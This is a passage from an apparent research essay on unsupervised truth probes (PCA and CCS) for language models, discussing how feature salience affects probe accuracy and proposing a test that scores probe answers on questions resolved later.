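If salience stays level, the PCA probe still gains 4 points because truth becomes more readable in the tasks where it is already the most salient feature. Reporting only this accuracy would make label-free probing seem to be getting better at finding truth. But the recovery gap also widens by 2 points, because the probe misses more in the tasks where another feature is most salient.

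If salience falls, supervised probes should keep improving while label-free ones get worse. Agreement between CCS runs wouldn't reveal the problem. In the two-feature example, when one feature is three times as strong as the other, about 80% of runs find the stronger one, whether it is truth or its competitor. The runs agree equally well in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes at least a few labels.

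These predictions all concern questions with known answers. To test Burns's larger claim, researchers could train a probe on a frontier model, fix the probe's sign, record its answers to yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer yet, and score them once the facts are known. With 100 questions, equally split between yes and no, 60 correct answers would be two standard deviations above chance. The probe would also have to be more accurate than the model's stated answers, since otherwise there would be little reason to use it.

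Questions on which most experts turned out to be wrong would be the most useful. A probe that has found the model's own beliefs should do better on these questions as models become more knowledgeable, while one that has found human opinion should keep getting them wrong, however large the model.
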